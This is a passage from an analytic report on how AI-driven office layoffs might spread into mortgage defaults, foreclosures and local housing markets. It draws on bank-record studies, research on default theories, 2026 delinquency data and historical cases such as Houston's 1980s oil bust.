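Bank records give much lower figures. The Associated Press' *More Americans shift money from checking and savings* (2025) reports Institute data showing a median balance of just over $1,000 for the lowest-income quarter of households and above $8,000 for the highest. With $8,000 instead of $30,000, the example owner would have 1.2 months of cover. But these records miss money that customers keep at other banks. Korea Daily's *Sharp Gaps in Bank Balances by Age, Household Type and Education* gives a median of $8,000 for all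 households, from the Federal Reserve's 2022 wealth survey, which covers accounts at every bank. The typical well-paid household therefore has more than $8,000, but it is hard to tell how much more. The owner's $30,000 is plausible for someone with that income, but it shouldn't be applied to all households.

The best bank figures on savings by tenure come from a JPMorgan Chase Institute study of the pandemic, which put median liquid assets at $1,786 for renters and $2,881 for mortgage holders. Mortgage holders had only 1.6 times as much as renters, a far smaller gap than FitzGerald reports for net worth. Averages can mislead here. GOBankingRates' *How Much the Average Homeowner Has in Savings vs. the Average Renter* puts the average renter's cash accounts at $16,930, more than nine times the Chase median, and a few large savers probably account for much of the difference.

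Renters also used up their extra pandemic savings faster. By the end of 2020 they had used about 75 percent, against 46 percent for mortgage holders, according to the JPMorganChase Institute. Balances have grown slowly since. In May 2025 the median balance was 23 percent above its 2019 level, compared with the 40 percent JPMorgan Chase would have expected from past trends, though some customers had moved cash into investment accounts.

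### Which bills people miss first

Most people cut their spending before they skip a bill. In a January 2026 survey by the Philadelphia Fed, 60 percent of renters and about 55 percent of owners with a mortgage had cut back in the past year, while 26 percent of renters and 17 percent of those owners had skipped or underpaid other debts or monthly bills. In earlier rounds, renters hit by a financial shock were more likely than owners to cut food or medical care, borrow from family or take an extra job, while owners were more likely to draw on retirement savings.

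Owners seem to protect their mortgage, since the 17 percent who skipped other bills is several times the share who default in a normal year. Renters seem to protect their rent less, or to be less able to. The share who had fallen behind on rent in the Federal Reserve survey was nearly as large as the share who had skipped other bills in the Philadelphia survey. The comparison is only suggestive, because these surveys don't record the order in which each household stopped paying.

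Some households were already struggling before any large wave of AI layoffs. CNN's *Struggling Americans are falling even further behind* (2026) reported that a larger share of people fell at least 30 days behind on their mortgage in the second quarter of 2026 than in any quarter since 2015, and that the share becoming seriously late on car loans was the highest since 2010.

### Bank records before a default

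The best test of the formula comes from customers who had both a mortgage and a bank account with Chase. Farrell, Bhagat and Zhao (2018), in *Falling Behind*, tracked money coming into checking accounts, account balances and mortgage payments for a year before and after each default. They split the customers who defaulted into two groups at the median balance of $794:

| | Lower balances | Higher balances |
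|---|---|---|
| Average savings | about $400 | about $2,200 |
| Average monthly mortgage payment | about $780 | about $1,000 |
| Fall in monthly income | $330 | $350 |
| Time from income fall to default | 3 months | 8 months |

The group with lower balances paid less towards the mortgage in the same month their income fell. The group with higher balances used savings to keep paying for months. If both had been spending everything they earned and didn't cut back, the formula predicts that savings would last 1.2 months for the first group and 6.3 months for the second. Default would follow three missed payments later, after about four and nine months. Both groups defaulted roughly a month sooner, perhaps because people stop paying the mortgage while they still have some money left for food. Households varied a lot around these averages, but the formula does fairly well.

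High earners fell behind on payments almost as quickly as low earners. In the top income quarter, where borrowers had earned over $110,000 on average when they took out the loan, payments started falling one or two months after income did, the same as in the lowest quarter. The pattern also held whether owners had plenty of home equity or owed far more than the home was worth. Borrowers who missed one payment, caught up and stayed up to date for a year had recovered their full income, while those who ended up in foreclosure had deeper and longer losses. Workers whose pay stays down may therefore face a higher risk of foreclosure.

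Everyone in that comparison eventually defaulted, so it can't show how often savings prevent default. Farrell and colleagues also measured the savings of a broader group of mortgage customers in January 2013 and counted their defaults in 2014. Of those with less than one mortgage payment saved, 2.54 percent defaulted, compared with 0.36 percent of those with four or more. Default rates were little lower for customers with savings beyond four or five payments.

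The JPMorgan Chase Institute later compared how savings and equity relate to mortgage default. Owners who owed 91 percent of their home's value and had less than one payment saved defaulted at a rate of 4.2 percent. The rate was 1.3 percent for those who owed 93 percent but had three to four payments saved. The institute cautions that this is only a correlation and that extra cash itself probably has a smaller effect, since savers may also be quicker to cut spending or get help from relatives, and some customers had money at other banks.

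People who have just lost a job would default at much higher rates than these. The rates cover all mortgage customers, most of whom kept their income that year, which is why more than 97 percent of even the group with almost no savings avoided default. Measuring savings in mortgage payments also makes households look safer than they are. The example owner has savings equal to ten payments, well past the point where more savings seemed to matter, but the same $30,000 also has to cover all other expenses, so it would run out in under five months.

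## From missed mortgage payments to foreclosure

Income usually dropped before a default in the Chase bank records, but economists have argued for decades about how many defaults come from falling home prices instead. The answer affects which places an AI income shock would hurt. If owners default because the home is worth less than the debt, layoffs cause defaults mainly by pushing prices down, and a city with a strong housing market is fairly safe. But a layoff can cause a default anywhere if owners default because they have run out of money.

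### Three theories of default

An owner with negative equity is "underwater". Ganong and Noel, in *Why Do Borrowers Default on Mortgages?* (2023), compare three explanations of why underwater owners default. Under the strategic theory, which dates from 1984, they stop paying because the home has become a bad investment, whatever their income. Under the cash-flow theory they stop because something has cut their income or raised their costs, such as a layoff, an illness or a divorce, and equity makes no difference. The double-trigger theory requires both. The table shows what an owner of each type does:

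| Type of owner | Income falls, home has equity | Income holds, home is underwater | Income falls, home is underwater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | pays | defaults | defaults |
| Cash-flow | defaults | pays | defaults |
| Double-trigger | pays | pays | defaults |

All three types default in the last column, which is why the Great Recession was so hard to interpret. Long-term unemployment reached a record high while one in four borrowers was underwater, so the rise in defaults was consistent with any of the theories.

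### Splitting defaults with bank records

Earlier researchers mostly worked from mortgage records, which give a borrower's income only at the time the loan began. To judge who had lost income, they used substitutes such as the local unemployment rate. But most people in a city with 10 percent unemployment still have jobs, so the local rate is a poor guide to any one borrower. Using it makes job loss look less important than it is, and home prices more important. Estimates of the share of Great Recession defaults that were strategic ranged from 30 to 70 percent.

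Ganong and Noel had better data. They used the same kind of linked Chase records as Farrell and colleagues, for 3.2 million mortgages, but with each owner's debt and an estimate of the home's value. They counted a default when a borrower was three payments behind. For 2008 to 2015, they had 52,519 defaults by underwater owners and 86,693 by owners with positive equity.

Monthly income alone doesn't show which homeowners were in financial trouble, because a 10 percent pay cut can leave one household unable to pay its bills and barely affect another. Income is also measured imprecisely. About a third of the owners with equity who defaulted had more money coming in than a year earlier, perhaps because severance pay and retirement account withdrawals look like income in bank records.

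Ganong and Noel dealt with this by using owners with positive equity as the comparison group. Someone whose home is worth more than the debt gains nothing by walking away from it, so something else must have gone wrong. The average fall in that group's income therefore shows what a default caused by real trouble looks like in these records. The next table gives the fall in monthly income over the year before default, as a share of the monthly mortgage payment:

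| Group | Fall in monthly income (% of a mortgage payment) |
|---|---|
| Defaulted, home had equity | 92.8 |
| Defaulted, underwater | 87.1 |
| All underwater owners, including those who kept paying | 0.9 |

Income in the second row would have fallen as much as in the first if no underwater defaults were strategic, and would have barely moved, as in the third, if all of them were. The actual fall was 94 percent of the way from the third row to the first, since (87.1 − 0.9) ÷ (92.8 − 0.9) = 0.94. So about 94 percent of underwater defaults required a bad event in the owner's life, and about 6 percent were strategic.

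Splitting the 94 percent into cash-flow and double-trigger defaults requires estimating how many underwater owners would have defaulted even with equity in their homes. In the raw Chase data, underwater owners defaulted about four and a half times as often as others. Much of that gap exists because prices fall furthest where people are also losing their jobs. To isolate the effect of negative equity, Ganong and Noel used the fact that when a region's home prices move, they always swing more in some cities than in others, presumably because building is harder there. Owners in those cities went further underwater for reasons that had little to do with their own finances.

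Measured this way, and after allowing for each city's mix of industries, negative equity raised the default rate by 43 percent. For every 100 owners who would have defaulted with equity, 143 defaulted without it, so negative equity was necessary for 30 percent of the defaults (43 of 143). Strategic defaults made up 6 percent of the total, which leaves 24 percent as double-trigger defaults. The other 70 percent were cash-flow defaults, which would have happened even if prices had not fallen.

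### How firm the split is

The 6 percent is the firmer of these numbers. It changed little from year to year and was no higher in states where lenders cannot pursue a borrower for debt left over after a foreclosure, although walking away costs less there. The share of strategic defaults was 13 percent among borrowers who missed three payments in a row, as someone who had decided to walk away would. It was 11 to 13 percent among owners who owed more than twice what their home was worth, but they were only 0.5 percent of defaulters.

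The 70 percent estimate depends on comparing cities, and other samples give different results. Among retirees, whose income doesn't depend on the local job market, Ganong and Noel put the cash-flow share at 86 to 88 percent. Among people with option adjustable-rate mortgages, a risky type of loan from the boom years, it was about 50 percent. Cash-flow defaults were about half or more of the total in all of these samples.

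A "life event" in this method is anything that makes an owner with equity default, including a divorce or a large medical bill, so none of these figures is the share of defaults caused by layoffs. The defaulters also had fairly modest means, with about $4,500 a month coming into their accounts and average balances under $1,800. A software manager with $30,000 saved, or anyone who believes their old salary is gone for good, might behave differently. They could reasonably stop paying on an underwater home while they still have savings, which would look more like a strategic default.

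But owners seem very reluctant to do that. A standard model of mortgage default predicts that people who owe more than 120 percent of their home's value will default after little or no fall in income. In the Chase data, these borrowers' incomes fell at least five times as much before they defaulted as the model predicted. To make the model fit, Ganong and Noel had to assume that defaulting feels as bad as a permanent 25 percent cut in living standards, because it damages the owner's credit or means losing a home they are attached to. Defaulting probably feels less bad to someone who has to leave the city to find work anyway, so the share of strategic defaults could be somewhat higher where a city's main industry is shrinking.

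### Job loss compared with lost equity

In *Can't Pay or Won't Pay?* (2018), Gerardi, Herkenhoff and colleagues reached a less one-sided conclusion. They used the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running survey of American households, to measure defaults between 2009 and 2013. Losing a job raised the likelihood of default as much as a 35 percent decline in equity did. In a 2015 version of the paper, they found that households with an unemployed head were about three times as likely to default as those with an employed head.

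They also found that strategic motives were important, estimating that more than 38 percent of households in default could have kept paying the mortgage without cutting other spending. Ganong and Noel repeated this test on the same survey and added their comparison group. By this measure, 39 percent of underwater defaulters could afford to pay, but so could 37 percent of defaulters who had equity and therefore no reason to walk away. The results are nearly the same for both groups, so they probably reflect errors in the survey's income and spending figures more than people's motives. The survey contained only 244 defaults, too few to confirm the 6 percent, but it also seems to provide little evidence for 38 percent.

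Both papers treat job loss as a major cause of default, which is the relevant finding for AI layoffs. An owner who loses a salary may default even with plenty of equity. Equity matters much more for what happens after the default.

### Selling before foreclosure

Most defaults do not end in a completed foreclosure. Some owners find work and catch up, some get their loan terms changed, and others sell. Data from Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), which collects mortgage records, give a rough idea of the proportion in 2026. Lenders completed about 7,300 foreclosure sales in June, or 88,000 at an annual rate. At the end of the summer roughly 870,000 loans were either 90 days late or already in foreclosure, about ten times as many. (This compares a yearly flow with a stock at one moment, so it isn't the odds that a given default ends in foreclosure.)

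Whether an owner can sell depends on the down payment, later price changes and the cost of selling. For a home bought for $450,000, with selling costs of 6 percent, the table shows what the owner would have left after repaying the loan, in thousands of dollars. Negative numbers are what the owner would have to add to repay it. The price falls are the past year's drop in Seattle, the drop in San Francisco in the 2028 memo, and the drop in Austin since its recent peak.

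| Owner | Owes | No price change | 4% fall | 11% fall | 23.4% fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put 3.5% down | 434 | −11 | −28 | −58 | −110 |
| Put 10% down | 405 | 18 | 1 | −29 | −81 |
| Put 20% down | 360 | 63 | 46 | 16 | −36 |
| Owes half the price | 225 | 198 | 181 | 151 | 99 |

A homeowner who owes 97 percent of the home's value has positive equity, but would need to find cash to cover the costs of selling. Counts of underwater owners therefore leave out some people who cannot get out of their mortgage by selling.

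Waiting also uses up equity. Suppose the owner who put 10 percent down has a loan at 6.5 percent interest and the same finances as the earlier example owner, with a $2,950 monthly payment and 4.6 months of cover. Early in a mortgage, most of each payment is interest, so about $2,600 of every missed payment adds to the debt. Seven missed payments would use up the $18,000 left over from a sale at the original price. Under the long shock, this owner would miss about seven payments before starting the new job and could not catch up afterwards. Selling in the first few months would have avoided foreclosure, but people who expect their old salary to return have good reason to hold on, and most people laid off in the past were right to expect some recovery.

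### Why falling prices made 2008 so much worse

Prime borrowers lost more homes in the 2008 crisis than subprime borrowers, who had weaker credit. The 2028 memo blames the crisis on loans that were bad from the start, a common view that is mostly wrong about who lost their homes. *The U.S. Foreclosure Crisis Was Not Just a Subprime Event* (National Bureau of Economic Research, 2015) summarises Fernando Ferreira and Joseph Gyourko's study of just over 19 million homes from 1997 to 2012. Subprime borrowers lost more homes than prime borrowers in only seven quarters, all early in the bust, and the difference came to 39,094 homes. From 2009 to 2012, prime borrowers lost 656,003 more homes than subprime borrowers did.

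Over the whole period, twice as many prime as subprime borrowers lost their homes, partly because there were far more prime borrowers. Prime loans were about 60 percent of the market, while subprime loans were usually about 15 percent and never more than 21. Subprime borrowers were therefore one and a half to two times as likely to lose their homes, a smaller difference than people usually assume.

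Ferreira and Gyourko also compared prime borrowers with cash buyers. Negative equity explained virtually all the difference between the two groups in foreclosures and short sales (sales for less than the debt, with the lender's agreement). It explained about two thirds of the variation in subprime borrowers' losses. Buyers' incomes and the quality of the house had no major effect.

This seems to contradict Ganong and Noel, who found that negative equity caused only 30 percent of underwater defaults. One reason for the gap is that owners in places with falling prices were also losing jobs, so some of the apparent effect of negative equity is an effect of lost income. The other is that Ganong and Noel count missed payments, while Ferreira and Gyourko count lost homes.

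A simple example illustrates the second reason. Suppose a layoff wave leads to 100 defaults among owners with equity and, for simplicity, that half of those owners sell in time, leaving 50 foreclosures. If the same owners were underwater, there would be 143 defaults, and almost none of the owners could sell without the lender accepting a loss. Ignoring short sales and changes to loan terms, all 143 defaults would end in foreclosure, so foreclosures would nearly triple even though defaults rose by less than half.

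Prime status in 2006 described a borrower's credit record and loan. It offered little protection to borrowers who lost their jobs after their homes had dropped in price by a third. The memo's "good" borrowers of 2028 would be in much the same position as the prime borrowers of 2009 if home prices fell as far.

### The mortgage market in late 2026

Prices have not fallen that far in most places. *November ICE Mortgage Monitor* (McBride, 2026) reproduces ICE figures showing that mortgage holders had $17.5 trillion of equity in the third quarter of 2026, a record for a third quarter. The data firm Cotality estimates that the average borrower had about $295,000 of equity at the end of 2025 (MBA Newslink, *Homeowner Equity Down in Q4, Cotality Reports*). Long-time owners in expensive states pull that average up. California alone has 49 percent of the 2.4 million mortgage holders with at least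 $1 million of equity.

The number of borrowers with very little equity matters more than average equity. EconoTimes' *U.S. Home-Price Growth Eases to 1%; Q3 Underwater Share Highest Since 2018* (2026) reports that about 1.1 million borrowers, or 2 percent, were underwater in the third quarter. The share was one in four during the Great Recession. Roughly 86 percent of borrowers, or 47.5 million, have more than 20 percent equity.

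Missed payments have nevertheless been rising. McBride (2026), in *MBA*, reports the third-quarter 2026 results of the Mortgage Bankers Association's (MBA) quarterly survey of lenders. Conventional loans have no government backing. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insures loans with small down payments, and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) backs loans to veterans and service members.

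| Loan type | Delinquency rate (%) | Change over a year (points) | Change in share 90+ days late or in foreclosure (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2.73 | +0.11 | +0.13 |
| VA | 5.00 | +0.50 | +0.60 |
| FHA | 11.74 | +0.96 | +1.97 |
| All | 4.42 | +0.43 | +0.51 |

The share of FHA loans in foreclosure was 1.89 percent, the highest since the first quarter of 2017. The share for all loans was 0.71 percent, up from 0.50 percent a year earlier. Both shares are low by historical standards. The overall delinquency rate is close to its pre-pandemic level, and ICE's separate measure of delinquency was 3.66 percent in September, lower than in any earlier September on record.

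The MBA's Marina Walsh points out that delinquency normally follows unemployment closely. Over the past year, however, delinquency has risen while unemployment has fallen. Walsh's explanations include wages that lag behind inflation, growing credit card and car debts, high mortgage rates for recent buyers, and the end of some pandemic-era relief. None of these requires a wave of layoffs, so the rise in missed payments is weak evidence that AI has begun to affect homeowners. It does mean that borrowers, at least those with FHA loans, would enter a wave of layoffs in a weaker position than in 2025.

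Data from the last crisis suggest how much today's equity would help. In 2011, when prices were at their lowest, Ganong and Noel's Chase sample had these default rates:

| Debt as share of home value | Share of borrowers in 2011 (%) | Default rate in 2011 (%) | Rough share of borrowers now (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100% | 19.2 | 8.7 | 2 |
| 80–100% | 23.9 | 3.2 | 12 |
| 80% or less | 56.9 | 1.2 | 86 |

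The overall default rate in 2011 works out to 3.1 percent. If borrowers at each level of equity defaulted at their 2011 rates, today's mix of borrowers would have a rate of 1.6 percent. This drop overstates the benefit of today's equity, because underwater owners in 2011 defaulted more partly for reasons unrelated to equity. If negative equity caused only 30 percent of their defaults, eliminating it would have lowered the overall rate to about 2.6 percent. So in a job market as bad as 2011's, today's equity would probably prevent a modest share of defaults. It would do much more to keep the remaining defaults from ending in foreclosure, because most defaulters could sell their homes.

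### The owners with the least protection

Low home equity is concentrated among recent buyers with small down payments. According to ICE's August figures, reported in National Mortgage Professional's *Record Home Equity Masks Growing Distress Among Recent FHA, VA Borrowers* (2026), 85 percent of underwater borrowers took out their loans in 2022 or later, and three in four have FHA or VA loans. Loans made since 2022 account for nearly 35 percent of active foreclosures. These owners bought when prices and interest rates were both high, and have gained little equity since.

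Underwater mortgages are concentrated in Texas and Florida, which together have 39 percent of the total. By the third quarter, Cape Coral had the largest share of its mortgages underwater among major markets, 11.2 percent, followed by Lakeland at 8.9 percent, Austin at 8.4, San Antonio at 7.4 and Tampa at 6.1. Dallas has the largest number of underwater mortgages, 63,000, though prices there are only 5.6 percent below their peak.

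According to ICE data cited by McBride, 362,000 borrowers are at least three payments late on a home worth less than they owe, up from 208,000 a year earlier and the most since 2018. They make up about a third of all underwater borrowers and have no easy way to sell. Some are underwater because they fell behind and unpaid interest increased their debt, so the figure doesn't measure how many people defaulted because of negative equity.

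There seems to be no published count of how many of these owners do office work that AI could take over. The evidence on loan types suggests that well-paid professionals are under-represented among them. Professionals are more likely to have conventional loans, where delinquency has barely risen, and to have put more money down. Secretaries and clerks, who are least able to adapt to losing their jobs, are more likely to have needed an FHA loan if they own a home. The youngest workers exposed to AI mostly rent.

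The geographic evidence is also mixed. In the 2028 memo, mortgage trouble begins in four cities, including Austin and Seattle. Austin has both a large technology industry and one of the highest shares of underwater owners. Seattle had the steepest price fall of any large market over the past year, at 4.0 percent, but isn't among the cities with the most negative equity. Cape Coral and Lakeland are not major centres of office work, so their owners face more risk from a fall in visitors, retirees or construction than from software.

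A crude estimate assumes that underwater borrowers are as exposed to AI as other workers. Manning and Aguirre's most exposed group is defined as about a quarter of all workers, so it would include about 275,000 of the 1.1 million underwater borrowers if each household has one earner. If employers cut 5 percent of those jobs in a year, about 14,000 underwater owners would be laid off, or 28,000 if each household has two earners. Even if all of them lost their homes, the total would equal only two to four months of foreclosure sales at the June 2026 rate.

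If layoffs also brought home prices down 11 percent, the number of laid-off owners who could not pay off their mortgage by selling would rise from 14,000 to as many as 90,000, on the same assumptions and with one earner per household. Roughly 6 million more borrowers owe between 80 and 100 percent of their home's value. After the price fall and 6 percent selling costs, anyone who owes more than about 84 percent of today's value would have to add cash to sell, and that probably includes most of these borrowers.

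## What happened to housing where many jobs went at once

How far home prices fall depends partly on where the layoffs happen. *Foreclosures, House Prices, and the Real Economy* (Mian, Sufi and Trebbi, 2011) estimated that where foreclosures added 12.6 percent to the supply of homes after 2007, prices fell by an extra 5.3 percentage points. If that ratio is a rough guide, prices would fall about 5.3 percent when 2,520 laid-off owners had to sell in one metropolitan area with 20,000 homes on the market. The example owner, who bought for $450,000 with 10 percent down, would keep $18,000 by selling at the original price but would be about $4,000 short of repaying the loan after that fall. If the same 2,520 owners were spread evenly across 50 areas of that size, prices would fall only about 0.1 percent in each, and the owner could sell and keep more than $17,000.

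The total loss of home value is about the same whether it is concentrated or spread out, but concentrated losses do more harm because they leave some owners unable to repay their loan by selling. The example also understates the harm, because in a single city many potential buyers have lost their jobs too, and the shops and restaurants that served them have fewer customers.

### How many other jobs go

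The long shock with spillover assumes that one service job disappears for every two office jobs lost. Economists call this kind of ratio a local multiplier, and estimate it as the number of non-tradable jobs that come with each tradable job in a city. Tradable industries, such as car making, sell mostly outside the city and bring money in, while non-tradable businesses, such as bakeries, depend on people nearby.

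The economist Enrico Moretti put the multiplier for American cities at 1.59 in 2010. Washington Monthly (2013) quotes him as saying that each "innovation" job, such as one in software design, creates five more local jobs. Moretti and Thulin (2013), in *Local multipliers and human capital in the United States and Sweden*, also found larger effects for highly skilled and high-tech jobs. If the figure of five held for losses as well as gains, a city that lost 1,000 programming jobs would eventually lose 6,000 jobs in total.

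The evidence for such high figures is shaky. Van Dijk (2015), in *Local Multipliers In United States Cities*, reproduced Moretti's 1.59 exactly from his own files but found problems with the method. Moretti predicted each city's growth from national trends in its industries, but the national totals included the city itself. He also treated all services as non-tradable, although New York's finance industry sells to the rest of the world. Correcting these and a few smaller problems reduced the multiplier to 0.84. The margin of error is wide, and plausible values run from about 0.25 to 1.4. After the corrections, the separate results for skilled and unskilled jobs were no longer statistically significant.

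Those estimates follow whole cities over ten-year periods. *Spillover Effects of Mass Layoffs* (Gathmann, Helm and Schönberg, 2017) looks at layoffs directly, using German social security records to find large plants that cut at least 500 jobs. It compares each affected district with others that had a similar mix of industries. The average layoff removed 1,700 jobs, or 1.9 percent of local employment. Four years later the district had lost more than 3,000 jobs, or 3.7 percent. Other firms accounted for about 35 percent of that loss, or roughly one job for every two lost at the plant. These firms did not start shrinking until a year after the layoff, so the layoff probably caused their cuts.

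| Estimate | Other local jobs per job |
|---|---|
| Moretti, US innovation jobs | 5 |
| Moretti, US manufacturing jobs | 1.59 |
| van Dijk, US tradable jobs | 0.84 |
| Gathmann and colleagues, Germany, all other firms | about 0.5 |
| Gathmann and colleagues, Germany, non-tradable firms only | 0.4 |

The assumption that one service job is lost for every two office jobs is close to the German results and lower than the American ones. It seems reasonable for about the first four years. With van Dijk's figure, 1,000 office cuts would affect 1,840 people instead of 1,500.

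AI layoffs may affect a city differently than plant layoffs do. A company that replaces its analysts with software can stay in the city and keep buying from local suppliers, which a closed factory cannot do. But Gathmann and colleagues chose comparison districts with the same industries to exclude the effects of industry-wide decline, which AI could cause. They also found the largest extra job losses at firms in the same line of business as the plant, so if a software firm cuts jobs, the city's other software firms may be at more risk than its cafés.

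By contrast, *Effects of mass layoffs on local employment* (vom Berge and Schmillen, 2023), another German study, found that local spillovers reduced the net job loss. Gathmann and colleagues, discussing an earlier version, attribute the difference to the much smaller layoffs it studied. If so, spillovers would be a problem mainly for places that lose a dominant employer.

### What forced sales do to the neighbours

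Foreclosures lower prices and falling prices lead to foreclosures, so a simple comparison can't separate the two effects. Mian and colleagues addressed this by comparing states with different foreclosure laws. In 21 states a lender has to go to court before selling a home, which is slow and expensive. Elsewhere the lender only has to give notice. In 2008 and 2009 about the same share of borrowers fell behind in both groups of states, 9.2 and 9.6 percent. But there were 2.3 foreclosures for every 100 mortgaged owners in the states that required a court case, and 4.7 in those that didn't. The foreclosure rate also jumped at the borders between the two groups of states, although residents of neighbouring zip codes on either side had similar incomes and credit scores.

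Prices fell further where lenders could foreclose more easily. Mian and colleagues estimate that foreclosures caused 20 to 30 percent of the national fall in home prices from 2007 to 2009, 15 to 25 percent of the fall in home building, and 20 to 35 percent of the fall in car sales. A wave of foreclosures therefore also puts builders and car dealers out of work. The estimated effect on prices would have been 50 percent larger if based on a simple correlation.

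Fast foreclosure may have an advantage, since the later published version, Mian, Sufi and Trebbi (2015), found some evidence of a stronger recovery, once foreclosures subsided, in states that don't require them to go through court. Those states include California, Washington and Texas, so of the four places where mortgage trouble begins in the 2028 memo, only Manhattan has the slower procedure.

Foreclosures can also spread from house to house. *Foreclosure Contagion and the Neighborhood Spillover Effects of Mortgage Defaults* (Gupta, 2019) studied adjustable-rate mortgages, whose payments jump on a set date. Small differences in the contracts made some borrowers' rates rise more than others', for reasons unrelated to their finances or their street. Each resulting foreclosure filing led to another 0.3 to 0.6 completed foreclosures within a tenth of a mile. Gupta attributes this to lower house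 prices, changes in banks' lending and neighbours' influence on each other's decisions.

*Foreclosure Spillovers within broad Neighborhoods*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, estimates that spillovers account for 61 percent of the growth in differences in foreclosure filings between neighbourhoods during the crisis. But *Are Foreclosure Spillover Effects Universal?* notes that estimates of the effect of foreclosures on nearby prices vary widely between studies, and argues that the effect itself varies over very short distances.

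Gupta's ratio does not fit the whole country now, because contagion needs neighbours who are already close to default or negative equity, and far fewer borrowers are underwater today than during the Great Recession. The ratio could still be about right for a new subdivision in Texas or Florida where most owners bought after 2022 with small down payments.

### Import competition and the borrowing that hid it

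Job losses from Chinese imports did lasting damage to factory towns. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) compared commuting zones, areas where most people both live and work, by how much their industries competed with Chinese goods. The surge in imports levelled off in 2010, but in 2019 the more exposed areas still had lower employment and income per person than they would otherwise have had. The effects resembled those of the decline in coal mining since the 1980s. Autor and colleagues conclude that many areas became poorer on average even after counting the benefit of cheaper goods.

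House prices in these areas mostly rose during the national boom, but by less than elsewhere. Xu, Ma and Feenstra (2020), in *Magnification of the “China Shock” Through the U.S. Housing Market*, argue that weak house prices then led to further job losses. By their estimate, the total effect of imports on employment would have been less than half as large if house prices had not responded. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2017), in *Response to Robert Feenstra, Hong Ma, and Yuan Xu’s Comment*, reject an earlier version of this argument because imports had themselves affected the house prices used in the calculation. When they used price changes that were plausibly unrelated to trade, their estimates of the job losses barely changed. The two groups disagree about how much housing added to the job losses, but both accept that the job losses held back house prices.

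Missed mortgage payments came years after the job losses. *Import Competition and Household Debt* (Barrot, Loualiche and colleagues, 2022) follows a 5 percent sample of Americans with credit records. Between 1999 and 2007, household debt more than doubled everywhere, but it grew by about 20 percentage points more in the areas most exposed to import competition than in the least exposed. Most of the extra debt came from existing homeowners borrowing against their homes to make up for lost income, mainly where house prices were rising fast. When prices fell, households in exposed areas that had borrowed more were more likely to miss mortgage payments and face foreclosure.

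Barrot and colleagues also found, in a survey of people's expectations, that households in the affected areas consistently underestimated how long unemployment would last. These owners were not necessarily reckless, since borrowing makes sense for someone who expects their old income to return. Together with rising house prices, the borrowing also kept default rates low for years in places that were already in trouble.

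Housing booms also hid the damage to employment. The American Economic Association's *Manufacturing layoffs stung less in cities where housing boomed* describes research on men without college degrees in 275 metropolitan areas. In 2006, the men in cities with big housing booms had much better employment than local factory losses would predict. By 2012, after house prices had fallen, most of that advantage was gone.

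Owners today have record equity, so the same pattern could recur. In a city with many laid-off office workers, missed payments might be low only because people are still borrowing against their homes. New credit-line balances and home-equity loans would be a better early indicator there than missed payments.

### Who moves away and who stays

People who leave a shrinking city avoid the local job shortage, but they also put homes up for sale. In *Locate Your Nearest Exit*, Foote, Grosz and Stevens (2015) traced how the local labour force shrank after mass layoffs in American counties. Moving out, fewer people moving in, retirement and disability benefits together explained over half of the decline, with migration the largest factor. During and after the Great Recession, far more people stayed but stopped working or looking for work.

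Employment among workers under 50 in the affected German districts barely fell, because they found jobs in other regions. Workers over 50 rarely moved, and their chance of having a job was 3.4 percentage points lower four years later. In the American areas hit by Chinese imports, the population fell noticeably only among people aged 25 to 39. Foote and colleagues found more movement than the import studies did, and suggest this is because those studies concern lower-skilled workers, who move less.

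Office workers with degrees would probably leave sooner, which would be better for them but worse for local landlords and sellers. But the German workers could move because other regions had jobs for them. If AI cuts the same occupations in Seattle, Boston and Austin at once, a laid-off analyst would gain much less by moving from one to another.

### When rents fall

Lower demand for housing also helps some people. Notowidigdo (2020), in *The Incidence of Local Labor Demand Shocks*, used decades of census data to compare cities where demand for labour rose with cities where it fell. A fall in demand for labour reduced the population by less than an equal rise increased it, especially among low-skilled workers, but home values and rents fell about as much as they rose. Notowidigdo's explanation is that homes remain when people leave, so prices and rents drop until it is worthwhile for others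 to stay. Much of the loss therefore falls on homeowners, landlords and public assistance programmes rather than on low-paid tenants.

A fall in rent can be large enough to cover the shortfall from a small pay cut. The example renter was $90 a month short after a 10 percent cut, and a 7.5 percent fall in rent would close that gap. After a 30 percent cut the renter would be $670 a month short, and rent would have to fall by more than half to make up the difference.

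Cheaper housing is also less of a cushion in the short run. Notowidigdo measured changes over ten years, while a tenant who loses a job can fall behind within a month and usually gets a lower rent only by moving or signing a new lease. The model also includes only renters. An owner with a fixed mortgage has the same payment when housing gets cheaper, and would get less from selling. So cheaper housing would mainly help service workers who keep most of their hours, not the people who were laid off.

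### Houston in the 1980s

Houston's oil bust is a closer parallel to AI layoffs than a factory closure, because the oil companies there employed many engineers, geologists and managers. Oil fell from $35 a barrel in 1982 to under $10 by 1986. According to Houstonia's *H is for Hope* (2020), the city lost 211,000 jobs between February 1982 and March 1987, about one in eight. Many businessmen came to one pawnshop owner to sell their Rolexes so they could pay the mortgage, according to The Texas Tribune (2020).

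Houston's foreclosures began before the worst of the price collapse in 1986. In October 1985 the Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that the mortgage company now called Fannie Mae had about one-sixth of all its foreclosed properties in Houston and had opened a special office there to handle them. One auctioneer said the city had the highest foreclosure rate in the country. Houston had been losing jobs for more than three years by then, so its housing market was already failing.

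There were other problems besides the job losses. Builders had put up far too many homes and offices during the boom. According to the FDIC, the federal agency that insures bank deposits, southwestern banks responded to trouble with their energy loans by lending more on real estate, although the property market also depended on oil money. Many owners were newcomers with no family nearby. An economist quoted in Houstonia describes people who had moved down from Michigan giving the banks their keys and going home. By the end of the bust, Houston had lost its entire banking industry.

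In Houston, jobs came back sooner than home values. By 1991, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991), the city's employment was growing at 3.5 percent a year, one of the fastest rates in the country. Apartment occupancy had risen above 92 percent, after dropping to 79 percent in 1984. House values still had not fully recovered, nine years after the job losses began. In *House Prices and Regional Real Estate Cycles*, Smith and Tesarek (1991) found that the bust also changed the price gap between better and worse homes, so a city's median price can be a poor guide to what any one owner would get for their home.

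### Why some cities escaped

Oil prices collapsed again in the mid-2010s. Anderson and Kogler, of the mortgage analytics firm RiskSpan, estimate that home prices in Houston, Oklahoma City and Calgary fell 5 to 15 percent as a result. With selling costs of 6 percent, a recent buyer who put 20 percent down could sell after a fall of about 15 percent and still repay the loan. Most owners in those cities would therefore have been able to sell and repay their loans.

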